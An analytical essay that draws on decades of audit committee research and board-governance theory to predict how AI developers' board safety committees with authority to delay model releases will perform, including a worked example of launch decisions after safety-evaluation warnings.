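# What audit committee evidence predicts about AI lab safety committees with release authority

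## What audit committees and AI safety committees do

An audit committee is a small group of a company's directors who oversee its accounts, its internal controls and the outside firm that audits it. American stock exchanges require nearly every listed company to have one. More recently, some AI developers have set up, or promised, a similar board committee to oversee the safety of their models. Some of these committees have a say in whether a model launches.

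That power matters when a safety evaluation, which tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves badly or has adequate safeguards, returns a worrying result shortly before a release. For example, a company might get such a result five days before it plans to release a new frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time). Some engineers think the result is real, others think the test was faulty, and the executives want to release the model. Four part-time directors, most of whom have other jobs, have the authority to say no, but they may not be willing to use it or know enough to do so.

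AI safety committees are too few and too new to study statistically. There are thousands of audit committees, and researchers have spent decades studying which ones do their job.

### One reporting cycle

An audit committee's job is to question management, internal audit and the external auditor, and to compare their answers. It does not prepare or audit the accounts itself. Management prepares them. Internal audit, a unit inside the company, tests the company's controls and reports to both the board and management. The external auditor, an outside accounting firm, examines the accounts and gives an opinion on them.

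Much of the audit committee's schedule comes from the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules, set out in NYSE's *Text of the Proposed Rule Changes*. The committee must meet every quarter to discuss the accounts with management and the external auditor. It may meet by telephone where company law allows, but it may not poll members one by one instead. It must also meet management, internal audit and the external auditor separately from time to time, because people mention things in private that they would leave out with the finance chief in the room. The auditor should tell the committee about any difficulties in its work, such as limits on what it could examine, requested documents it did not get, and serious disagreements with management. The committee may also want to hear about corrections the auditor proposed but then dropped as too small to matter. At least once a year, the auditor reports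 on its quality controls and its ties to the company.

The step that most resembles a launch decision is the audit committee's year-end recommendation on the company's accounts. *Audit Committee Disclosure*, a December 1999 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of public companies, requires the committee to state whether it recommended to the board that the audited accounts go into the annual report. The members' names appear beneath the statement. For an AI company, release authority means the power to delay or stop the launch of a model, held alone or with the full board. This recommendation is the closest the rules bring an audit committee to such authority, and the board makes the decision.

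An expert panel had wanted stronger wording, in which committees would state that they believed the accounts were fairly presented under accounting rules. The SEC's first draft, the proposing release also titled *Audit Committee Disclosure* (1999), instead proposed that committees say whether anything had come to their members' attention that made them believe the accounts were materially false. Companies worried about lawsuits and about finding anyone willing to serve, so the SEC settled for the recommendation. It also conceded that a committee would probably rely on what management and the auditors told it. A member who signs therefore vouches for the committee's discussions and the conclusion it drew from them.

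### How the American rules took shape

The SEC became interested in audit committees in the early 1940s, after it investigated the auditing of the drug company McKesson & Robbins. The stock exchanges adopted their first audit committee requirements in the 1970s, largely with the SEC's encouragement. But according to CFO magazine, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt complained in 1998 that some committees met only a few times a year, reviewed the accounts superficially and included members who were unqualified or too close to management.

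The New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers responded by sponsoring the Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees, a panel of eleven regulators, accountants and executives. The committee issued ten recommendations on February 8, 1999. A March 1999 memo by the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, *Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees*, groups them under independence, effectiveness and accountability.

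The panel objected that the old independence rules left too much to the board's opinion. The New York Stock Exchange had let a former officer of the company count as independent if the board thought he would exercise independent judgment. The panel wanted committees made up solely of independent directors, and rules that listed what disqualified a director, including employment by the company within the past five years. The memo cites a press count in which about 125 of 860 public companies had current or former insiders on the committee.

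To make audit committees more effective, the panel recommended that every member be able to read a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, or learn to within a reasonable time, and that at least one have accounting or financial management experience. It also wanted the committee to meet regularly with internal audit, so that nobody would see such a conversation as "treason against management." Much of the rest dealt with the external auditor, who was to answer to the board and the committee and discuss with them both whether the company's accounting was legal and how aggressive it was.

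The exchanges turned most of this into listing rules by December 1999, according to the SEC's fact sheet *Rules for Enhancing Audit Committee Effectiveness* (1999), though the New York exchange cut the five-year wait for former employees to three years. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1999) reports that a number of listed companies told the exchange the changes would not meaningfully help to prevent fraud. Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering warned that the pressures against accurate reporting would remain, and that companies might rearrange their internal flow of information without publishing better accounts.

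After a run of large accounting scandals, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. In section 301, Congress ordered the SEC to make the stock exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee fell short of certain standards. The expertise rule in section 407 is much less strict, requiring a company only to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one "financial expert" and, if not, to explain why. In defining that term, the SEC had to consider whether a person had gained an understanding of accounting principles, internal controls and what audit committees do through experience as an accountant, auditor or finance chief, or in a similar role.

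The SEC carried out section 301 in 2003 through Rule 10A-3, which it adopted in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. Most companies had to comply by October 31, 2004 at the latest. The rule's text as of June 2026, in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, has five requirements:

1. Every member must be an independent director. A member may take no consulting, advisory or other fee from the company beyond pay for board service, and may not be an "affiliated person," roughly someone who controls the company or shares a controller with it. Fees to a spouse count, and so do fees to a law firm or bank in which the member is a partner.
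2. The committee itself appoints, pays, retains and oversees the external auditor, who reports directly to it. If management and the auditor disagree about the accounts, the committee is responsible for resolving the dispute.
3. The committee must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, including a confidential and anonymous channel for employees.
4. The committee may hire its own lawyers and other advisers.
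5. The company must pay for the auditor, the advisers and the committee's running costs, and the committee determines how much is appropriate.

A company that fails any of these requirements can lose its listing, after a chance to fix the problem. The requirements don't give the committee a veto over publication. Its power comes mostly from the second one, because a company cannot file a proper annual report without an auditor's opinion, and the auditor works for the committee.

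### Three conditions and three measures

The rules rest on a theory of what makes such a committee work, and the theory has three parts.

A director is *independent* if they have no ties, such as employment, money or friendship, that would make it hard to oppose management. The legal test in Rule 10A-3 covers only fees and control, so a director who has been the chief executive's friend for thirty years can pass it.

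*Expertise* is the knowledge a committee needs to judge the reports it receives. For an audit committee that means accounting, and for a safety committee it means model evaluation and security.

*Information access* is a committee's ability to get complete and timely facts, including from people other than senior management. Congress addressed this indirectly, by requiring ways for information to reach the committee. The auditor reports directly to the committee, and employees can write to it anonymously. Under section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, the chief executive and finance chief must certify that they have told the committee about serious control problems and any fraud involving management. The information may still be false or late, which is harder to legislate against.

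To test whether the conditions matter, researchers need some sign that a committee did its job. *Audit Committee Composition and Effectiveness* (Malik, 2014), a review of the research after Sarbanes-Oxley, describes the usual approach, which treats a committee's makeup as the input and the quality of the company's reporting and controls as the output. Three outputs recur in this literature, and each misses something.

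A **restatement** is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. It is public and hard to dispute, because the company itself admits the error. But restatements include only the errors that somebody caught, so a company whose false accounts nobody questions looks the same as an honest one. A tough new committee that finds old mistakes can also make its company look worse. The chief executive and finance chief have a reason to keep errors quiet, because under section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley they must repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling the company's stock if misconduct leads to a restatement.

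A **material weakness** is a flaw in internal controls serious enough that a significant accounting error could go undetected. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls every year and the external auditor to report on that assessment. Unlike restatements, material weaknesses can come to light before any harm is done. But detection again depends on how hard a company looks, so a careless company may report fewer weaknesses than a careful one. Good controls also do little to stop a chief executive who orders people to bypass them.

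**Abnormal accruals** are the part of the gap between a company's profit and its operating cash flow that researchers consider unusual. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million while its operations brought in $70 million of cash. The $30 million gap consists of accruals, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. If researchers estimate from the company's sales growth, equipment and industry that $22 million would be normal, they treat the remaining $8 million as a sign that managers may have pushed the profit up. Researchers like this measure because it catches manipulation that never led to a restatement, but it is a guess. An honest company with an unusual business will show large abnormal accruals, and a manager who meets a profit target by cutting research spending may show none, because the cut raises cash as well as profit.

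None of the three measures isolates what the committee did, because each reflects the combined work of management, auditor and committee. A company with honest managers will score well even if its committee is inattentive. The measures also miss the event of most interest for AI, in which a committee privately reviews a number, rejects it and has it changed before anyone outside knows.

### From accounts to model launches

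A safety committee oversees the safety of an AI developer's models. It is a committee of the developer's board or of the board that controls the developer. OpenAI has the best-known one. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee would have authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed, and company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases.

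Release authority is, on paper, a more direct power than any that Rule 10A-3 gives audit committees, but safety committees have much less support. If audit committees fail at something even with the backing of the law, auditors and a regulator, a safety committee without that backing will probably fail at it too. Audit committees' successes are weaker evidence about how safety committees will perform, because those successes may depend on the backing.

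The biggest difference is in the standards available to each committee. When an auditor objects to a number, both sides can consult the same accounting principles, though they may still disagree about how to apply them because accounting is full of estimates. Launch decisions have few settled standards for questions such as how much help with a dangerous task is too much, or how many failed tests out of a thousand are too many. Under OpenAI's plan, the company would write a framework with success criteria for launches and the committee would approve it. The directors would therefore judge each model against a standard that they and the company had set and could presumably revise.

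An audit committee that doubts management can turn to an outside auditor whose livelihood depends on registration with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Sarbanes-Oxley created the board, which also sets standards for the firms that audit public companies, inspects them and disciplines them. A company's officers also break the law if they mislead an auditor in order to falsify the accounts. Some outside testers of AI models are very good, but no comparable system licenses and inspects them, so a director with two conflicting test reports has less basis for deciding which to believe.

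Audit committees also review accounts in much the same form every quarter, so directors learn what normal looks like and notice when something changes. Thousands of companies do this, which makes statistical studies possible. By contrast, only a handful of companies release frontier models, and they do so at irregular intervals. Each model may have abilities that the last one lacked, so last year's tests may no longer be the right ones.

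Objections from a safety committee also disrupt the business more than objections from an audit committee. Most disputes over accounts end with a changed number, and the report still goes out. A safety committee can sometimes get a comparable fix, such as an added safeguard, but if the fix takes two months, it delays the launch by two months while competitors ship. An audit committee's willingness to correct a profit figure may therefore be poor evidence that a safety committee would delay a launch.

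Last, failures in financial reporting and in AI safety put different people at risk. Congress wrote Sarbanes-Oxley to protect investors, who can vote for directors, sue them and sell their shares. If a company reports a false profit figure, it can correct the figure and repay investors some of what they lost. A dangerous model may harm people who never bought anything from the company and have no vote on its board, and correcting the safety report afterwards would not undo that harm.

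## Theory: why the power to delay depends on information

A committee can have the legal authority to stop a launch and still approve every AI model it sees, because nobody has told its members anything that would give them a reason to object. Economists have long studied this problem in ordinary companies, where outside directors meet a few times a year and know far less than managers. They built their economic models around shareholders and profits, so some of the assumptions fit an AI developer badly.

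### Separating proposal from approval

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Fama and Jensen tried to explain why large companies survive even though their managers own little of them. These managers bear little of the loss when a project fails, so the owners need some protection. Fama and Jensen distinguished decision management, which means proposing projects and carrying them out, from decision control, which means approving the proposals and checking the results. They argued that organizations whose managers don't bear most of the financial consequences survive because they give these jobs to different people. At the top, the board has decision control. It approves major decisions and hires, pays and fires the senior managers.

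Release authority fits this scheme neatly. Researchers and executives propose a launch and carry it out, and the committee approves it or doesn't.

Knowledge in a large organization is scattered, and much of it is hard to pass on. A director can't learn in an afternoon what an engineer learned from six months with a model. Fama and Jensen pointed out that people who work together easily learn how good their colleagues' work is, and they thought a board should use that knowledge. They expected directors to ask lower-level managers about the decisions of top managers, and they quoted an accounting textbook that describes the audit committee as a point of contact between the board, the auditors and the executives. They also expected several senior managers to sit on the board, where colleagues could not fire them without the board's consent. The independence rules later barred managers from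 audit committees, so members have to learn what insiders know some other way.

Outside directors also need a reason to make the effort, and Fama and Jensen thought it was reputation. Most outside directors hold senior jobs elsewhere, and the pay for a board seat is small compared with the value of their reputation, which suffers if oversight breaks down so badly that an outside buyer takes over the company. The threat of a takeover also protects shareholders when the board fails them.

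Neither incentive carries over well to AI safety. Takeover bidders look for companies whose shares could be worth more, and a developer that often delays its launches may be a more tempting target than one that puts the public at risk. Reputation is also a weak incentive to hold back a dangerous model, because people can see a competitor ship first but can't see the accident that the delay prevented.

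Fama and Jensen's account of nonprofits may be a better guide. Nobody can buy a nonprofit against its board's wishes, so nonprofits usually keep insiders off the board and fill it with large donors, who have their own money at stake. University trustees are mostly donors with no special knowledge of research, so they rely on faculty committees, outside peer review and formal rules about who reports what. A safety committee of part-time directors needs similar ways to get information, but a donor's stake in a university has no obvious counterpart when the people at risk are the public.

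### The right to decide and control of the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyzes what happens when the person with the right to decide knows less than the person making the proposal. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is actual control over the decision.

In their model, a board and its managers choose among several projects, or choose none. Nobody knows at first which projects are good, and each side can spend effort finding out. If the board finds out, it picks the project it likes best. If only the managers find out, they recommend their own favorite, and the board approves it because it has no better idea. Before subtracting the cost of its own effort, the board can expect a payoff of

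EB + (1 − E)eαB

where E is the chance that the board learns the facts, e is the chance that the managers do, and B is the value to the board of its best project. The term α is the fraction of that value the board gets, on average, when the managers choose. Suppose the board has a 30 percent chance of learning the facts and the managers have a 90 percent chance. The managers' recommendation then settles the matter 63 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.9), although the board could overrule them every time.

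A rational board may choose to stay in this position. Its gain from looking a little harder is proportional to (1 − αe)B, which shrinks as the managers become better informed and more trustworthy. Overload and urgency reduce checking further. Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a product will be obsolete, the less time a board should spend checking it, because checking uses up the period in which the product can earn money. If a frontier model leads its competitors for only a few months, a committee that cares about revenue will check it quickly. Aghion and Tirole also remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. The same could happen to a committee that first hears about a model in launch week.

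The rubber stamp depends on the assumption that the managers' favorite project is at worst harmless to the board, and that may not hold for AI. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the options would do real damage. An uninformed board can then refuse to approve anything until the managers prove that their proposal isn't the damaging one. This works only if the information is "hard", meaning the board can verify it. A safety committee's position is closer to this case than to the main model. A test score can be fairly hard information, but the committee would have much more trouble verifying that the company ran the right test.

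Close oversight has a drawback in this model too, because managers who expect the board to overrule them put less effort into finding things out. At an AI developer, a team might run fewer tests for dangerous abilities if it expects the results to stop its launch.

### Why an independent board may hear less

Directors who depend on the chief executive for information have to consider what he may withhold. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, modeled a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him. Sometimes only he learns a fact relevant to the choice of project, and he decides whether to share it. The board then gathers some information of its own and decides how hard to monitor. If the monitoring succeeds, the board imposes the project it prefers. Otherwise the chief executive chooses, with the board's advice.

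A CEO who tells the board more gets better advice, but also makes the board more likely to take the decision away from him. More independent boards monitor harder, so beyond a certain degree of independence the CEO stops sharing information. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board, a prediction that researchers have since tested on company data.

The argument depends on the CEO wanting the board's advice. If a safety committee only approves or blocks launches, executives lose little by withholding information from it, however friendly its members are. Adams and Ferreira found that independence does no such damage in countries where one board advises and another monitors, and they suggest that an American audit committee performs part of the monitoring board's role. On that reading, independence would not harm a safety committee, but the committee should not rely on anyone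 volunteering information.

Adams and Ferreira also assume that a board can't simply punish a chief executive for withholding information, because part-time directors may not know what they need. That assumption is less plausible for a safety committee with a list of evaluations that the company must run before each launch. Its members would notice a missing result, though they still may not know what to ask for about dangers that nobody thought to put on the list.

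Later models give more support to tough boards. *Biased Boards* (Tim Baldenius, Xiaojing Meng and Lin Qiu, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) also finds that friendly boards hear more from the chief executive, but that aggressive ones discover more for themselves. Which kind is better depends on how much the chief executive knows. AI executives see test results first but may know little more than the directors about abilities that nobody has tested for, which favors a board that investigates. An earlier working paper with the same title found that communication improves if the board can commit itself in advance. Launch criteria that a committee fixes before testing begins, and can't easily revise, might serve as such a commitment.

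*Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2022) contains the model closest to a frontier launch. When a project is new in this model, the chief executive designs the test that produces the facts, whereas in Adams and Ferreira's model the chief executive already has the facts and decides whether to share them. The paper's examples of such tests include product safety experiments.

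For example, suppose new projects are equally likely to be worth anything from −100 to +100, and the chief executive wants to go ahead with any project worth more than −10. She designs a test that all of those projects will pass. The projects that pass are worth 45 on average, so a board that requires an average value above zero approves them all, including those worth less than zero. So does a board that requires an average of 30. The board has to require an average of 50 to make her raise the pass mark to zero.

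Gregor and Michaeli conclude that only a board strongly biased against approval gets a properly demanding test, and that mild skepticism has no effect. But the strongly biased board will also reject a routine project that everyone can see is worthwhile. Their model seems to describe a safety committee better than Adams and Ferreira's does when the company designs its own evaluations, and it weakens the case for choosing friendly members.

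### A worked launch decision

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how information, independence and expertise combine. Suppose 3 percent of models are unsafe, a delay causes a loss of 1 unit, and an unsafe launch causes a loss of 20 units, including harm to the public. Suppose also that a delay is long enough to fix whatever is wrong.

With no further information, the expected harm from a release is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than the harm from a delay, so the committee releases the model. It should delay only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 5 percent.

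The committee now gets a safety evaluation that catches 80 percent of unsafe models and gives a false alarm on 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 30 are unsafe, and the evaluation flags 24 of them, along with 97 of the 970 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 24 in 121 chance of being unsafe, or about 20 percent. The expected harm rises to about 4, so the committee delays, even though about four in five warnings are false.

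The table shows what happens after such a warning if the committee lacks one of the conditions.

| After a warning | Chance of danger, as members see it | Expected harm they count | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 20% | 4.0 | Delay |
| The warning never reaches them | 3% | 0.6 | Release |
| They count a fifth of the harm | 20% | 0.8 | Release |
| They read the test poorly | 4% | 0.8 | Release |

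When the warning never arrives, the model is as dangerous as before, but the members cannot know it. Members who count only a fifth of the harm know exactly how dangerous the model is, but they may care more about their seats or their friendship with the chief executive than about strangers. In this example, they would have to ignore about three quarters of the harm before their vote changed, so a slight bias would not affect the decision.

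The members who read the test poorly catch 40 percent of unsafe models and see danger in 30 percent of safe ones. Of the 303 warnings they see per 1,000 models, 12 are real, so they are right to give each warning little weight. If they overrated their judgment, they would delay 291 safe models to stop 12 unsafe ones.

Without a committee, 1,000 launches cause 600 units of harm. A committee that meets all the conditions delays 121 models and misses 6 unsafe ones, and the delays and misses together cause 241 units of harm. A committee that lacks any one condition approves everything, so the harm returns to 600 units. Economists call such conditions complements, because each is worth more when the others are present. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) builds a theory of production on a similar idea, that a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the product. Replacing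 the chief executive's friends on a safety committee with strangers therefore achieves nothing if the strangers never see the test results.

The result in the table depends on the cost of delay. All the conditions are necessary only if a delay costs between about 0.8 and 4 units. At a cost of 0.7, members who read the test poorly or count only a fifth of the harm would still delay after a warning, and they would release only if they received no warning. Above 4, even a committee that met every condition would release. So as commercial pressure to launch raises the cost of delay, a weakness in any one condition is more likely to lead to a release.

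We need evidence from real committees to know how often each condition fails in practice, because the arithmetic can't show this. If 19 in 20 warnings already reach safety committees, a better reporting channel would achieve little, and the problem is more likely to be who the members are.

The table also changes one condition at a time, but real executives adapt to the committee they have. They have most reason to hide a warning from members who would act on it, and can safely show it to members who would ignore it. Both committees would then approve the launch, and an outsider who checked only whether the warning reached the directors would think better of the captured committee, which saw the warning and ignored it.

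The remedy suggested by Aghion and Tirole's footnote is to refuse any launch proposed without a test result. In the example, executives would then show the committee all 879 clean results. The other 121 models would be exactly those that had triggered a warning, so the committee would delay them just as if it had seen the warnings. But the members must know which tests were due and be willing to delay a launch without direct evidence of danger. They also need to know how many times the company ran each test. If each run has a 20 percent chance of missing the danger, and the runs are independent, ten runs on an unsafe model have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one clean result that executives could show the committee.

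## Company records on independence, expertise and ties to management

Most evidence about audit committees comes from comparing the committees of companies whose accounts went wrong with those of companies whose accounts apparently didn't. To reconstruct a committee as it stood before a failure, researchers use the proxy statement that a listed American company sends its shareholders before each annual meeting. It lists the directors, their recent careers, their shares and any significant business they do with the company.

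Agrawal and Chadha (2002), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, used a simple version of this method. They searched news databases for American companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 and kept the 159 with usable records. They matched each one with a control company that was in the same industry, had not restated in the previous two years, and was closest in stock market value. They took their data from the last proxy statement before each restatement to avoid counting directors appointed in response to it.

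Matching on industry and size rules out some explanations, such as that some industries have harder accounting, but the control group may still include companies whose errors nobody caught. The restating companies also vary, because a restatement can correct either a deliberate misstatement or a mistake, as Sievers and Sofilkanitsch (2018) point out, and 21 of Agrawal and Chadha's companies had reported too little profit. Investors still took the corrections seriously, with share prices falling by an average of 5.6 percent relative to the market over the three days around the announcement.

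### How much independence

In this sample, about 94 percent of a committee's members were independent on average, at both the restating companies and the control companies. The typical committee in both groups had no members with ties to the company. The damage insiders do can't be measured from a sample with so few of them, so the lack of a difference is only weak evidence that independence doesn't matter.

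Committees varied more in the early 1990s. *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (Klein, 2000) covers 687 annual records of large American companies from that time. Outsiders held a majority on 87 percent of the audit committees, but only 43 percent consisted entirely of outsiders. Klein estimated abnormal accruals for every company instead of relying on restatements. She counted unexplained reductions in profit as well as unexplained increases, since managers sometimes want to report lower profits.

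After adjustment for size, debt, past losses and several other features, abnormal accruals were about a third smaller at companies whose audit committees had a majority of outside directors. The typical company in the sample had assets of about $3.1 billion and abnormal accruals of about 4 percent of assets, so the difference comes to roughly $40 million. Committees made up entirely of outside directors had no detectable advantage over those with only a majority, a result that doesn't support the American rule requiring every member to be independent.

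The result also depends on the cutoff she chose. In a simpler version of the test, the relationship disappeared when she moved the cutoff from half the committee to 40 or 60 percent. Most audit committees are small, so moving it that far should reclassify only a few companies, and a finding that depends on a few companies is fragile. A real threshold at one half is still possible, because a majority can outvote everyone else.

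The published version, *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (Klein, 2002), also reports that abnormal accruals rose sharply when companies reduced the independence of their board or audit committee. This result is more persuasive because it compares each company with its own past, which removes any lasting differences between companies. It could still arise because a new chief executive changed both the directors and the accounting.

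Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, examined 88 restatements of annual results from 1991 to 1999. They matched the companies with controls of similar size in the same industry, on the same exchange and with the same type of auditor. Companies with independent committees restated less often. The 88 cases involved no allegations of fraud, but a further test on 44 fraud and no-fraud companies gave largely the same results. However, Lin, Li and Yang (2006), in *The effect of audit committee performance on earnings quality*, found no significant link between independence and restatements in data from fiscal year 2000. In their sample only committee size mattered, and companies with larger committees restated less often.

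These results support keeping insiders from dominating a committee. They give much less reason to remove the last insider, who may know things the other members don't. Agrawal and Chadha considered this possibility, and one of their results fits it. The chief financial officer sat on the audit committee at about 10 percent of the control companies (roughly 16) and 2 percent of the restating ones (roughly 3). The difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for other features of the committee, so it is weak evidence at most. A safety committee could get an insider's knowledge without giving an executive a vote by having the head of safety testing attend its meetings.

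### Standing by the auditor

A dispute over a going-concern report is probably the event in company records most like a dispute over a launch. An auditor with serious doubts about whether a company can survive the next year must say so in its report. Managers usually hate such a warning because it can frighten lenders and customers, and the audit committee may have to decide whether to side with them or the auditor.

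Carcello and Neal (2000), in *Audit committee composition and auditor reporting*, studied companies that were in financial distress in 1994, a sample of 217 manufacturers according to Klein. The auditor was less likely to issue a warning when a larger share of the committee's directors were affiliated, meaning they had ties to the company or its managers.

One reason may be that auditors feared losing their jobs if they issued a warning and the committee gave in instead of protecting them. Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, followed large audit firms that had issued new going-concern warnings between 1988 and 1999. More independent committees were better at protecting the auditor from dismissal, and this relationship grew stronger over the period.

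When a company dismissed its auditor, the independent members of its audit committee became more likely to leave. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pressed them to leave. Either way, a committee can lose its independent members just after the conflict in which it needed them, and a later count of independent directors would not show why they left.

Affiliated directors also seem to affect what companies tell the public. In another study of distressed companies, *Audit Committee Independence and Disclosure*, Carcello and Neal (2003) found that the ones with more affiliated directors discussed their chances of survival more optimistically in the notes to the accounts and in management's commentary. A safety committee might face a similar problem with the wording of a company's published safety report.

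Later findings are mixed. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* reports no significant link between any committee characteristic and going-concern warnings, in contrast with studies of data from before Sarbanes-Oxley. If nearly every committee is now formally independent, there may be too little variation left to study. Cardwell, Sennetti and Poulson (2011), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Need for Audit Committee Independence*, also present contrary evidence from the textile industry. But Wu, Hsu and Haslam found that, among British companies that later failed, warnings were more common where the committee had more independent directors and more financial experts. Because every company in their sample failed, a warning would have been right in every case, so the additional warnings can't have been false alarms.

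Pomeroy and Thornton (2008), in *Meta-analysis and the Accounting Literature*, pooled earlier studies on independence to see why their results conflicted, and found that much of the conflict came from differences in what the studies measured. Independence was more clearly linked to audit quality, including support for going-concern warnings, than to accrual quality. This makes sense because an audit committee deals directly with the auditor but never sees most of the entries that make up a profit figure. It also suggests that an independent safety committee would be more useful for protecting the people who run the tests than for directly catching flaws in the tests.

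The evidence is less clear on whether committee members should own shares. Carcello and Neal found that members with smaller shareholdings protected auditors better. However, Klein found much lower abnormal accruals where an outsider with at least 5 percent of the shares sat on the committee, though only about a dozen of her records (1.7 percent) had such a member. *The Relationship between Audit Committee Characteristics, Financial Statement Restatements, and Audit Fees* (Almutairi, 2019) also links share ownership to fewer restatements in family businesses. These findings may be compatible, because long-term owners have a reason to prevent false accounts, which hurt them when discovered, while a going-concern warning can lower the share price at once. Delaying a launch can do the same, so large shareholdings are probably a bad idea for members of a safety committee.

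### What kind of expert

Agrawal and Chadha found no effect of independence but a large effect of expertise. The audit committee had at least one independent director with a background in accounting or corporate finance at 33 percent of the control companies, compared with 15 percent of the restating companies.

They report that an expert lowers the probability of a restatement by 0.22, but this figure applies to a sample in which half the companies restated. Suppose that one of two similar companies restated, and that only one of the two has an expert on its committee. Without knowing which company has the expert, we would consider each equally likely to be the one that restated. Their estimate implies that the chance for the company with the expert is about 28 percent instead of 50. Restatements are much rarer among companies in general. If 3 percent of companies without an expert restate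 in a given year, the same estimate implies that about 1.2 percent of companies with an expert do, which would still be a big improvement from adding one director.

Abbott and colleagues also found fewer restatements where the committee included a financial expert. Lin and colleagues did not, even though their data come from almost the same period as Agrawal and Chadha's. Researchers define expertise differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. A retired accountant and a retired chief executive who once supervised a finance department can both count as experts under a broad definition.

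In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) tested whether investors value accounting expertise differently from other financial expertise. They studied 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect, comparing each company's share price movement over the three days around the announcement with the movement they would have expected otherwise. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert, but there was no reaction to other financial experts. The gains were concentrated in companies that already had strong governance, which led DeFond and colleagues to conclude that expertise helps only where both the expert and the company are in a position to use it. This fits the idea that expertise and strong governance are complements.

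*Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* found a similar rise in share prices for financial experts among 136 appointments from 1990 to 2001, most of them at small companies. But share prices are weak evidence because they reflect what investors expected from a director before she had attended a meeting. They would be even less useful for judging a safety committee, because investors might sell when a company appoints someone likely to delay its products, even if she is an excellent choice.

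Cohen, Hoitash and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Audit Committee Industry Expertise on Monitoring the Financial Reporting Process*, found that accounting experts who also knew the company's industry generally oversaw its reporting better than those who knew only accounting. Many accounting estimates depend on facts about the business, such as how quickly stock goes out of date or how often customers return a product. An accountant from another industry can check whether the company applied the rule correctly but may not notice that the estimate is unrealistic.

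A company could appoint the wrong kind of technical expert to its safety committee, just as it could appoint the wrong kind of financial expert to its audit committee. A former software executive can know a lot about technology without being able to tell whether a test would have revealed a model's dangerous abilities. By analogy with the accounting results, the committee needs at least one member who has designed or run such tests, preferably on models like the company's own.

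### Why the reviews disagree

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, concluded in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that the research did not support requiring every audit committee member to be independent. Malik (2014) was much more favorable, concluding that independent and expert committees improve financial reporting and auditing.

The two reviews asked somewhat different questions. Romano asked whether the evidence justified a particular legal requirement, and a benefit from an independent majority doesn't show that a company gains anything by replacing its last insider. Klein's results are consistent with both reviews. Malik's selection of studies may also have made the record look better than it is, because the review covers eight leading journals and, with two exceptions, leaves out unpublished papers. Journals tend to prefer studies that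 find an effect, so those that find none are more likely to go unpublished.

Velte (2017), in *The link between audit committees, corporate governance quality and firm performance*, reviewed a broader set of 117 studies from many countries, covering 2007 to 2015. Financial expertise had the most consistent support, mainly from studies of accruals. A fairly large number of studies also linked independence to better earnings quality. The evidence on social ties was too limited and contradictory to support a conclusion.

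Velte used vote counting, which tallies how many studies found a statistically significant effect. The method is simple, but it ignores how large the effects were and can mislead when studies are small. If a real effect is modest and each study has only a 40 percent chance of detecting it, most studies will find no significant effect, and a reader who counts votes may conclude that the effect doesn't exist. Vote counting also can't correct a flaw that most of the studies share.

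### Independent on paper

So far "independent" has meant that a director has no job, family connection or business relationship that a researcher could find in the company's filings. This is independence in form. Independence in substance means that the director could oppose management without suffering for it, and filings may not show whether this is true.

Friendship between committee members and the chief executive is the clearest example. In *The Audit Committee: Management Watchdog or Personal Friend of the CEO?*, Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014) separated friendships formed in places such as clubs and charities from connections that mainly carry professional advice. Where members had friendship ties, companies bought less auditing and manipulated their earnings more. Their auditors were also less likely to issue going-concern warnings or report weaknesses in internal controls. The advice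 connections did no apparent harm.

Adams and Ferreira argue that a friendlier board may hear more from the chief executive. If friends on a committee did learn more, that did not make up for their reluctance to act on it in these data. Professional connections showed no harm, which is encouraging for AI because few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked or studied together. A rule excluding everyone who had ever shared an employer with the chief executive would remove much of the available expertise, perhaps for little benefit.

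A director may also feel loyal to the person who brought her onto the board. Cassell, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-Opted Audit Committees*, measured the share of audit committee members who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Companies with a higher share were more likely to misstate their accounts, even though the members who joined after the chief executive could all pass the legal test for independence.

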